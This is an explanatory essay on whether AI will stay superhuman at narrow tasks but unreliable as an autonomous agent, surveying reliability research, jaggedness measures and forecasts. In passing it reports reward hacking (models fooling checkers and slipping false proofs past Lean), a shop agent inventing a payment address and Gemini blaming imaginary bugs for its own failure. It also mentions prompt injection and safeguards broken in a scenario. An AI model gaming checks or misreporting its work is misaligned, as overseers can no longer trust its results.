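# Worlds where AI is superhuman at narrow tasks and unreliable as a general agent

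## What a jagged-capability world is

A jagged-capability world is a possible, long-lasting situation in which AI systems outdo every human at certain tasks, such as programming, mathematics or making images, while general AI agents stay too unreliable to do open-ended work without human supervision. Researchers use the word "jaggedness" to mean that an AI system's abilities are uneven compared with the human pattern, so it can be very strong at one task and oddly weak at another that looks no harder. A general agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and in varied settings, choosing its own actions. A program that only proves theorems on request doesn't qualify, but a system that could keep a small firm's accounts for a year, chase late payers and flag anything odd would.

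Few people dispute that AI is uneven now, but they disagree about whether the unevenness will last long enough for jobs, laws and institutions to adapt to it. It could last that long in three rather different ways.

In the simplest version of this world, developers keep producing better theorem provers and coding systems, but AI's ability to complete long, messy jobs alone levels off, perhaps because the training that produces the strong skills doesn't improve this one. Success rates on a fixed set of agent tasks would then stop rising, and a single technical discovery could end the situation.

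Agents might also keep improving but never catch up with what people ask of them. Suppose an agent learns to handle a month of bookkeeping without errors. Bookkeeping becomes cheap, the firm stops thinking of it as the hard part, and it now wants an agent to run the finance department. Success rates on any fixed set of tasks would climb each year, yet people would spend as much time supervising agents as before. This possibility is hard to test because a sceptic can always say that some harder task is the one that matters. The fairest measure is probably how much of their work people let agents do unsupervised.

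Or people could choose to hold agents back. Developers would know how to build reliable general agents, but laws, agreements or their own policies would stop them. They would instead build what is usually called tool AI, meaning AI that deliberately lacks either broad generality or the autonomy to act on its own. "Unreliable" is slightly misleading here, because there need be nothing wrong with the technology. A change of policy would end this situation, and a single developer ignoring the restrictions might end it too.

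### Capability and reliability

Where the shortfall is technical, it is in reliability, which is different from capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, based on how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how much damage its failures do.

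Their consistency score shows why accuracy alone is not enough. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents might both succeed 90% of the time but differ in consistency. One completes the same nine tasks out of ten on every run and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 90% chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. A manager would quickly notice this difference, because she can give the first agent its nine tasks and do the tenth herself, but she has to check everything the second agent does.

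Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did general assistance tasks involving web browsing and files, and simulated customer service for an airline. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made the agents' tools fail. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in general assistance. Most of the agents coped well with broken tools, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and developers have since replaced the newest models in the sample. The result is therefore stronger evidence that reliability can lag behind capability than that it still lags by as much.

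How reliable is reliable enough? It depends on what a failure costs. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person reviews the output, and still be unacceptable on its own. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, puts this dependence into a formula. The benefit of using an AI system on a task x is

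U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

where σ²(x) is the expected squared error on that task and q stands for the stakes. A large q means that mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and a small q means that they are expensive. Using the system pays when σ² is below q. The trouble is that users can't see σ² for the task in front of them and have to go by the average over the tasks they bring. In Gans's model the AI system knows the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. If the density of those points is λ, the average error works out at 1/(3λ), so a user who can't see the weak spots should adopt the system only if λ is at least 1/(3q). Make errors ten times as costly and the system needs ten times the density.

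Gans illustrates the same model with a bridge on pylons that has a 2-meter span followed by a shaky 8-meter one. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the longer span, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. If she can tolerate an average of 6 meters, she shouldn't cross, even though the engineer's average is within her limit. Benchmark averages can mislead users in the same way, because users spend more of their time in the gaps than the number of gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons gives spans of 1 and 4 meters. The bridge is just as uneven, with 80% of the distance still on the longer spans, but the average underfoot is now 3.4 meters, so she can cross.

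The model is very stylized, and it fits single questions better than long jobs. Still, it suggests that AI capabilities can stay uneven forever without agents always needing supervision, provided that agents become good enough for the stakes even where they are weakest. For the jagged-capability world to last, either the improvement has to stop or the stakes have to rise with it. The boundary can also move without any change in the AI, because undo buttons, insurance and cheaper checking all raise q.

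How hard a result is to check matters in training too. A task is checkable if a program can quickly and cheaply judge the result right or wrong, as with a proof in a formal language or code that has to pass a set of tests. An open-ended task has a goal that is partly unstated, and judging success is slow, expensive or open to dispute. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an open-ended task that staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an agent, which was to run a shop. The agent sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up their price, and told a customer to look for it by the store, where it would be wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

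Developers can train directly on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts, an automatic checker scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. *The State Of LLMs 2025*, a review of the year's language models, gives mathematics and code as the typical subjects because fixed procedures can label their answers as correct. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) attributes much of the jagged shape to this method, with abilities spiking near tasks that a checker can score. He adds that benchmarks are checkable almost by design, so developers can train toward them. This is a reason to expect published scores to overstate models' strongest abilities. A model may also learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score from the checker without doing what the task's designers wanted.

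### Where the word comes from

Researchers noticed that machine abilities were uneven before anyone called them "jagged." In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation of this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that evolution spent millions of years on seeing and walking and very little time on abstract reasoning, so the skills people find effortless are the complicated ones. This explanation predicts that machines will be weak at skills evolution has long favored, but that prediction has only partly held up. The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) notes that AI has made steady progress at recognizing faces, producing language and reading social situations, all of which evolution also rewarded.

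The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which were first circulated in September 2023. The 758 participants, all from Boston Consulting Group, first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

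Of these consultants, 385 had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 subtasks, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster. Human graders gave the work an average mark of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the introduction.

The other 373 had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in notes from interviews with company insiders, though the spreadsheet looked sufficient by itself. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction. The consultants with AI were quicker, and graders who didn't know the right answer found their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even the wrong ones.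 Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the lower accuracy to over-reliance, as the consultants tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and followed it to the wrong conclusion.

The experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers designed the brand case to be difficult for GPT-4 and adjusted it through several rounds of pretests. It also measured people using AI rather than AI alone, and the model is now several generations old. The idea of a "jagged technological frontier" has held up, though. This is a boundary that runs through an ordinary piece of work, where tasks on either side seem similarly difficult and the worker has no sign of which side she is on.

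Karpathy used nearly the same phrase in July 2024, when he posted about "jagged intelligence", his name for models that solved complex math problems yet got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The two uses differ slightly, since the consultants' frontier is about where AI helps people and Karpathy's phrase describes the models themselves.

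Mollick has since tied jaggedness to bottlenecks, the parts of a job that AI does worst or slowest and that therefore limit the whole job, in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He also uses "Jagged AGI" to describe a system general enough to resemble artificial general intelligence (AGI) but with gaps that people still have to cover.

### Measuring jaggedness

Humans are uneven too. The best chess player in a town may be a terrible cook. In people, though, one skill often predicts similar skills, which is not the case in AI, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. An employer can therefore learn much less from a model's exam result than from a graduate's. For the same reason, any measure of jaggedness needs a human pattern of skills for comparison.

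Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, all of them at Google DeepMind, propose one. For each task i they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ, and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails people. They then clip it at a limit C, for instance 3, so that one enormous score can't swamp the rest:

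z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all N tasks, with z̄′ as their mean:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

A model that beats people by the same margin everywhere gets 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin everywhere. The index can't exceed C.

Their worked example has two tasks, a 2025 mathematics competition with 15 questions and a set of visual puzzles. Human contestants average 6.24 in the competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is 6.96/3.5, or 1.99. On the puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores.

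| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Mean | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On this measure the later model is both better and smoother, because its weaker side improved more than its stronger side. But the result depends partly on the tests. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50 on the mathematics competition and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that got everything right would still have an index of about 0.47. The index also can't register mathematical ability beyond what the competition tests. The baselines differ too, since the mathematics score compares the model with people good enough to enter the competition, while the puzzle score compares it with ordinary human performance.

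Clipping can also hide growing gaps between capabilities. Suppose a model's true z-scores are 10 in mathematics and 0 in planning, which gives a standard deviation of 5. With C at 3, the 10 becomes a 3 and the index drops to 1.5. If the mathematics score then rose from 10 to 100, the index would stay at 1.5. If planning also rose from 0 to 1, the index would fall to 1.0, and the model would appear less jagged even though the real gap had grown about tenfold. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and mention an alternative that uses medians. This scenario concerns vastly superhuman peaks, for which the plain list of scores is more informative than the index. The index also measures only how well a model scores, not whether it would score the same if tested again, so a low index is no evidence that agents are reliable.

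### Best case, worst case and December 2026

*On Jaggedness* describes how two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same uneven profile of AI abilities. One judges AI by its best performance and sees it keep improving, while the other judges it by its worst, sees basic mistakes in every new model, and concludes that progress is slow. Which measure is right depends on the job. The best case matters for settling a conjecture, since one correct proof is enough no matter how many attempts failed. The worst case matters for an agent with access to a company's bank account, since a single mistake could cause a large loss. The essay also warns people who consider the worst case the cautious measure. By the time a very jagged system's weakest skill reaches the human level, its other skills will be far above that level, so anyone who waited for the weakest one will have noticed the system's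 capabilities very late.

December 2026 partly resembles this scenario. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI but doubts that it could yet run a business alone. He found that its failures were no longer simple errors but lapses of taste and judgment that it didn't notice by itself. The same model produces acceptable work on about 41% of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. There is no sign that the present situation is permanent, since a rise of that size in about a year is hard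 to reconcile with agents that have stopped improving. The rise is consistent with agents that improve while people's demands grow faster, and it doesn't show whether anyone will choose to hold agents back.

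## The view that uneven ability will last

People can expect AI to stay uneven without expecting progress to stop soon. Helen Toner, interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, argued in October 2025 that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things. One of her examples in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the published version of her talk, is an experiment in which several models had to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini sold some, which would have been almost unimaginable a year or two earlier. It then wrote a blog post about the technical bugs that had got in its way, including a publish button that didn't respond. According to an editor's note, all but one of the bugs were imaginary, and Gemini had failed to click in the right place.

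Examples like this date quickly, and Toner's argument doesn't rest on them. It rests on differences between kinds of work.

### Why some work suits AI better

AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming because developers can train models on tasks that a program can score. Toner contrasts these with business strategy, where nobody finds out for years whether a plan worked, and with scheduling a child's summer camps. Some camps last a day and others a week, only some are accredited, and the child's friends are going to only a few of them. Scheduling gets harder with two or three children. None of this takes much intellect, but it would be hard to write a program that scores the result.

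Jobs also differ in how easily a worker can give a model the context it needs. A programmer can paste code straight into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who spends nearly all her time managing CSET's finances. The colleague has to use several clumsy Georgetown websites and partly outdated guidance documents. She also has to know who can approve an exception, which people to email and which to call, and how to stay on good terms with them. Toner doubts that anyone could paste all this into a model, and she suspects that a system that learned to do the job at Georgetown would have to start again somewhere else. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she said that most jobs have messy context like this and that people haven't fully grasped how much this limitation will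 shape what AI can do.

Another argument for lasting unevenness is that some agents face adversaries. Nobody is trying to make the AI fail when a scientist uses it with her graduate students, but an agent on the open web meets customers and hackers who try to trick it, and a military agent faces an enemy with every reason to do so. Toner thought in 2025 that prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, was already holding back the use of agents. She accepts that models are getting harder to trick, but expects a wide gap between industries that can tolerate some trickery and those that can't.

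Physical work is the most obvious weakness, so many people now define artificial general intelligence as the ability to do all *cognitive* work, often meaning anything a person could do remotely. Toner points out that such a system would already be very uneven in ability. The line between cognitive and physical work is also blurry. An event planner can do most of the job from a screen, but she will probably do it worse if she can never walk through the venue. Some materials scientists have automated labs that mix powders and liquids and measure the results, but Toner's husband, a chemist, does research that involves building a part in a machine shop, finding that it doesn't quite work, and building another. An older colleague could advise him by video, which would count as remote work, but the advice would draw on 40 or 50 years of lab experience. One reader of the talk commented that teaching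 an electronics lab over Zoom during the pandemic had been nearly impossible.

Her last example is relationships. AI can already build a relationship with one person through text. Toner thinks it will take much longer for AI to match an experienced executive at running a video call full of people who want different things, or at earning a supplier's trust over several years.

Toner says her view is compatible with AI becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run, and with severe disruption well before then. She compares AI progress to an example from her chemical engineering degree, a box of fluid with a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Anyone can predict that the temperatures will eventually blend, but until then the fluid is full of swirls, hot spots and cold spots, and there would be little sign of blending from a molecule's position among them. The comparison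 is weak support for permanent unevenness, because the box does even out. In the ChinaTalk interview, she said she expected people to spend the next 5 to 10 years exploiting AI's strengths. She wasn't certain that jaggedness would persist, and she called progress that is both rapid and even possible but not her best guess. Her case is for a long and turbulent transition, and she doesn't argue that the unevenness would still be there in fifty years.

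### The cost of exact instructions

Someone could probably write down exactly what a good summer of camps looks like and let a program score it, but that might take longer than planning the summer. In a September 2026 blog post, *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer gives the effort of writing such specifications as the main reason to expect that agents will keep needing supervision.

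The argument starts from reward hacking. Kruer thinks the only real fix is a rigorous specification, a statement of the goal so exact that it has no gaps to exploit. Writing one takes knowledge of the field and skill at specification, a skill many good software engineers lack. In most fields, hardly anyone has both.

Chip design, where engineers do write such specifications, gives an idea of how much labour they require. By Kruer's account, a typical processor project has about three people specifying and validating for every one designing, and some have five. If everyone earned the same wage and AI did all of the designing for free, the wage bill would fall by only a quarter at three to one, and by a sixth at five to one. Engineers also often have to revise a specification because they discover what they want while building the chip. A high-level specification, such as one that defines what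 every instruction in a family of processors must do, is more stable. But checking a finished design against it is impractical with current methods, so engineers write more detailed specifications, which take more work and have to be updated when the design changes.

This is why Kruer isn't persuaded by AI's success with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A theorem is already an exact specification. Mathematicians had examined this one for decades, and it was easy to translate into the proof language Lean. Experts have audited Lean carefully, yet models have still got false proofs past it by exploiting bugs. Very little office work has a comparable specification or checker.

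People could instead review what the AI produces, but they read slowly, and even experts miss things. Kruer cites the backdoor that an attacker slipped into xz, a widely used compression tool, and the deliberately flawed changes that University of Minnesota researchers got into the Linux operating system. Kruer concludes that only three sorts of firm can let AI work alone: those that can tolerate failures, those with a few narrow tasks and clear guardrails (such as call centers), and those that already pay for exact specifications, as chip designers and drug developers do.

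The chip ratio is anecdotal, and it comes from an industry where mistakes are unusually expensive because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacturing it. A rough specification is good enough when failures do little harm. A deeper problem with the argument is that people routinely delegate work without exact specifications. A new bookkeeper works without a formal definition of good accounts, filling the gaps with common sense and asking when she isn't sure. An employer has to spell everything out only if the worker will exploit omissions, so the argument holds for as long as reward hacking persists. Kruer calls the obstacles "seemingly endemic to current architectures", which leaves room for later systems to be different.

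### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach similar conclusions from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world and stayed under human control. They distinguish three stages that are each limited in how fast they can go: inventing new AI methods, building products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and firms. Factory owners got little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only once they had rearranged whole factories around production lines.

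Most of this is about how fast AI spreads and doesn't depend on its abilities being uneven. The two authors' follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), makes this clear by basing its argument about jobs on the speed of diffusion. Some of their reasons do concern agents, though, and the most important is that mistakes made while learning can do harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used much the same loop, in which better technology allows more realistic driving, which produces better data. It took them more than two decades, because they couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Booking travel or answering customers is less dangerous than driving, but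 mistakes there still do enough harm to slow the loop down. And because much of what an organization knows is unwritten, developers may have to go through the loop separately in each industry or each firm.

Testing beforehand is a poor substitute for this experience. The essay describes a sepsis prediction tool, sold by the medical software company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

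Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that the economically valuable tasks AI would have to master will keep changing, as they did for the firm whose agent had mastered bookkeeping. They change because people shift to work that AI can't yet do.

Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He said the rise in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues had found was only five or ten percentage points. He also said that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, it can do high-stakes work, and it can run without a person. In a jagged-capability world, that limit lasts for a long time.

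Software engineering is the profession where AI's abilities are furthest along, as *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) points out, so Narayanan used it as his test case. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for it. Narayanan estimates that coding was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would get 50% more done in a day, a big gain but far less than tenfold. He thinks the deciding and delivering are, if anything, growing.

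Narayanan said in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientific discoveries, in which someone connects fields that had seemed unrelated. The Riemann proof came four months later. Whatever one thinks of that proof, "nowhere close" is no longer a safe description of AI in mathematics. His broader claim, that AI does much better at tasks a program can verify, is less affected, because proofs are among the most verifiable kinds of work. He also made an explicit exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In October he was still arguing that AI is a normal technology, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

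### Whether unevenness is built in

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who devised the jaggedness index, expect AI abilities to remain uneven for more technical reasons. They call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and of the way developers scale them up. They cite research from 2013 that found blind spots in neural networks, and later work in which large language models had abilities that no one could have predicted from smaller ones, though they note that other researchers attribute these sudden jumps to how the tests are scored. They also suspect that training toward specific goals may make models' strengths more pronounced. Still, they allow that jaggedness could be temporary, and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

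These findings suggest that weak spots are hard to predict, not that they are permanent. A better reason to expect lasting jaggedness is that the index compares models with people, and a system that learns so differently from people would match their pattern of skills only by coincidence. But even an extremely jagged AI might not need a supervisor, for example if it were slightly better than any human at running a company and vastly better at algebra.

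### The Plateau scenario

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has worked out year by year what such a world might look like. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) describes five possible futures with two endings each, meant as aids to planning and not as forecasts. In one, called Plateau, AI settles into useful but narrow applications.

This view starts from four assumptions. Developers run out of high-quality data, so adding computing power improves AI less and less. Agents can't manage long tasks with many steps. Businesses adopt AI gradually, because each use needs customization, security reviews and staff training. And investors lose interest when the promised transformation of the economy doesn't arrive.

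In the story, the agents stall because of checkers, the programs that grade models' attempts at tasks during trial-and-error training. By 2026 most AI chips are used for this training, on anything from calculus to online shopping. Every field needs its own checker, so the companies have coding agents write them. The training works very well for tightly defined tasks, but the skills don't carry over to other tasks, and models often learn to fool the checker. AI-written checkers are even easier to fool. Early in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run five times larger than any before it.

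In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the new agent is only slightly more reliable. AI stocks crash and many startups fail, but life with AI is rather pleasant. People use cheap coding assistants and research tools, small models run on phones, and doctors learn to cross-check AI's recommendations. Most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is just another tool.

In "Decentralised Mayhem" the gamble succeeds, and FrontierAI's system works reliably over long periods. A rival soon matches it and publishes its model for anyone to download, with safeguards against malicious retraining. Outsiders break the safeguards within months, and criminals use the agents to attack retailers, shipping networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then hurriedly ban the open release of large models. The plateau lasts only a year or two in this ending. AI's abilities stay uneven in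 the long run only in "A Bright Winter".

The scenario did well in predicting that coding agents would become routine in software teams by mid-2026 and that reward hacking would remain a problem. But its two largest assumptions, that AI capability would reach a general ceiling and that funding would run out, were wrong. The Riemann proof is the clearest evidence against a ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Funding also continued. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote in February that investors were worried about whether AI spending would pay off, but that the four big platform companies had announced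 $650 billion of it. In November, Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading, according to a headline repeated by Linford (2026) in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*.

For the scenario to hold, AI's strengths must therefore keep growing, investors must keep paying, and agents must still be unable to work alone. In some ways this is harder to believe than a shortage of data, which would have held back strong and weak skills together. Now something has to hold back agents in particular, even as rich companies spend heavily to remove it. On the other hand, Kruer's problem gets worse as AI improves, because better models produce more work for people to specify and review.

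### Limits and delays

How many of these obstacles would remain after decades of effort? The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything humans do, and sees no task that it couldn't learn. Developers can pay people to be recorded at work, then train the next model on the recordings.

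That might well handle the case of Toner's colleague and the Georgetown finance system. A year of recordings would capture much of the unwritten knowledge, though it would be an expensive way to automate one job, and the procedures would keep changing. New employees also arrive without this knowledge and pick it up over some months. If AI could learn on the job as they do, developers wouldn't need the recordings. Missing context therefore only delays automation, and the length of the delay depends on how easily a model can learn a new workplace. Physical work also looks like a source of delay, but slow robots wouldn't stop an agent from running a finance department.

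Slow feedback is a harder problem to solve. No training method can reveal by next week whether a ten-year strategy will succeed. Human strategists face the same problem, yet some become good at strategy from a small number of cases. Slow feedback limits what developers can achieve by training on checkable rewards, but it limits AI in general only if no other way of learning works.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading someone to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit of what is possible. If they're right, that limit applies equally to people and AI, so it gives no reason to have a person supervise the AI.

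Adversaries are the most likely of Toner's obstacles to remain however much AI improves, because attackers get better AI too. An agent doesn't have to be impossible to fool, since human employees also fall for fraud. But a trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on all the others, while a con man has to deceive each bank clerk separately.

The remaining obstacles depend on what people are willing to hand over. In an interview excerpted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work they can't specify precisely, such as figuring out what to do next, because "unknown unknowns" will make them reluctant to leave it to AI. People may also keep work that depends on relationships, since a supplier can insist on dealing with a person however capable the AI is. These obstacles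 could last a long time, but they are closer to choices than to technical barriers. Narayanan himself expects the technical barriers to be overcome. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, he listed unreliability, unwritten knowledge and regulation among the obstacles between today's AI and a transformed economy, and he thought that a couple of decades of gradual adoption would deal with them even if the models never improved.

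## The view that uneven ability is a short phase

Some forecasters expect the obstacles that keep agents from working alone to be gone in two or three years rather than a couple of decades. They rely on two arguments, and either could be right without the other. The first is that developers can use existing methods to fix one weakness after another until no important ones are left. The second is that AI will soon do AI research and find whatever fixes people haven't.

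### One weakness at a time

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that steadily fixing models' handicaps could make them much more capable. He thought GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence it needed for office work, but that some obvious handicaps kept it from using that intelligence. Early language models, for instance, had to answer hard math problems more or less immediately, without working through the steps. He estimated that getting them to write out their steps could help as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. He called improvements like this "unhobbling". METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had measured their combined effect on a set of agent tasks. The bare GPT-4 model completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later additions to the same model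 brought it to nearly 40%.

The underlying models were improving too. Aschenbrenner estimated that developers' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold. He saw three major handicaps remaining. GPT-4 lacked background on the company using it, like a clever new employee who hadn't yet read any of the company's documents. It could think coherently for only a few minutes' worth of work, while real projects take weeks. It also couldn't use a computer as a person does. He called an AI without these handicaps a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, learn how the company works, message its colleagues, and spend weeks completing a project alone. He expected something like it by the end of 2027.

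This is also a reply to the comparison with electricity, because firms would have to reorganize far less for a drop-in worker than factory owners did for electric power. Such a worker might arrive while most firms were still adapting to the earlier, uneven models. The jagged-capability world would then end, and the economic effect of AI would come in a jump, which Aschenbrenner compared to a sonic boom.

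Aschenbrenner gave his forecast large error bars and allowed that AI might get stuck at the level of an expert chatbot. That hasn't happened. Models now reason at length and operate computers, though they still have the new employee's problem, as Toner's colleague and her Georgetown websites illustrate. The argument's weak point is that fixing every handicap on a list doesn't show that the list was complete. Some weaknesses become visible only when agents are good enough to attempt the work. Mollick now complains about agents' taste and judgment, which few people worried about when agents could hardly fill in a web form.

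### Doubts that events overtook

Still, people who doubted that the next fix would work have a poor record. Situational Awareness gives the example of MATH, a set of high school competition problems. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the accompanying paper suggested that bigger models alone wouldn't be a practical solution. Models reached 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024.

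Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open math problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most but still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

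In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisits a forecast she made on January 14 and soon considered too low. She was forecasting time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress looked faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

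In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after its predecessor. This was half of Cotra's median, but there were ten months to go. Even if the horizon kept doubling only about every seven months, as it had since 2019, it would pass 30 hours by December. In March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain because the test had few tasks that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra puts more weight on the individual results. The test included 19 tasks that would probably take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It solved only four reliably, and that number matters more to a manager deciding whether to let it work unsupervised.

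Cotra also questions whether agents need to handle ever longer tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months are collections of shorter tasks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might split projects of any size into pieces for AI workers. She doubts this would fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project, and dividing six months of work into pieces that can be done without that understanding might take two months.

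Most of these surprises were in math and programming, where a program can check the answer. Todd notes that forecasters who expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now were right. The record is a good reason not to predict that AI will fail the next benchmark. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, although agents' recent gains on freelance projects suggest that progress there can be quick too.

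### AI that does the fixing

Developers don't need to find every weakness themselves if AI can take over the search. Aschenbrenner accepted that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but he thought automating AI research alone would be enough. Millions of automated researchers might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and they could work on whatever AI was still bad at. This argument is awkward for people who expect jaggedness to last, because it relies on AI's uneven abilities. AI is unusually good at writing code and raising scores, which make up a lot of AI research.

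*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The story begins in mid-2025, with agents that can order a burrito or add up a budget but bungle so many tasks that few people use them. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, and by early 2026 its Agent-1 model has made the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. The story compares Agent-1 to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". It knows more facts than any human and practically every programming language, but it is bad at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before.

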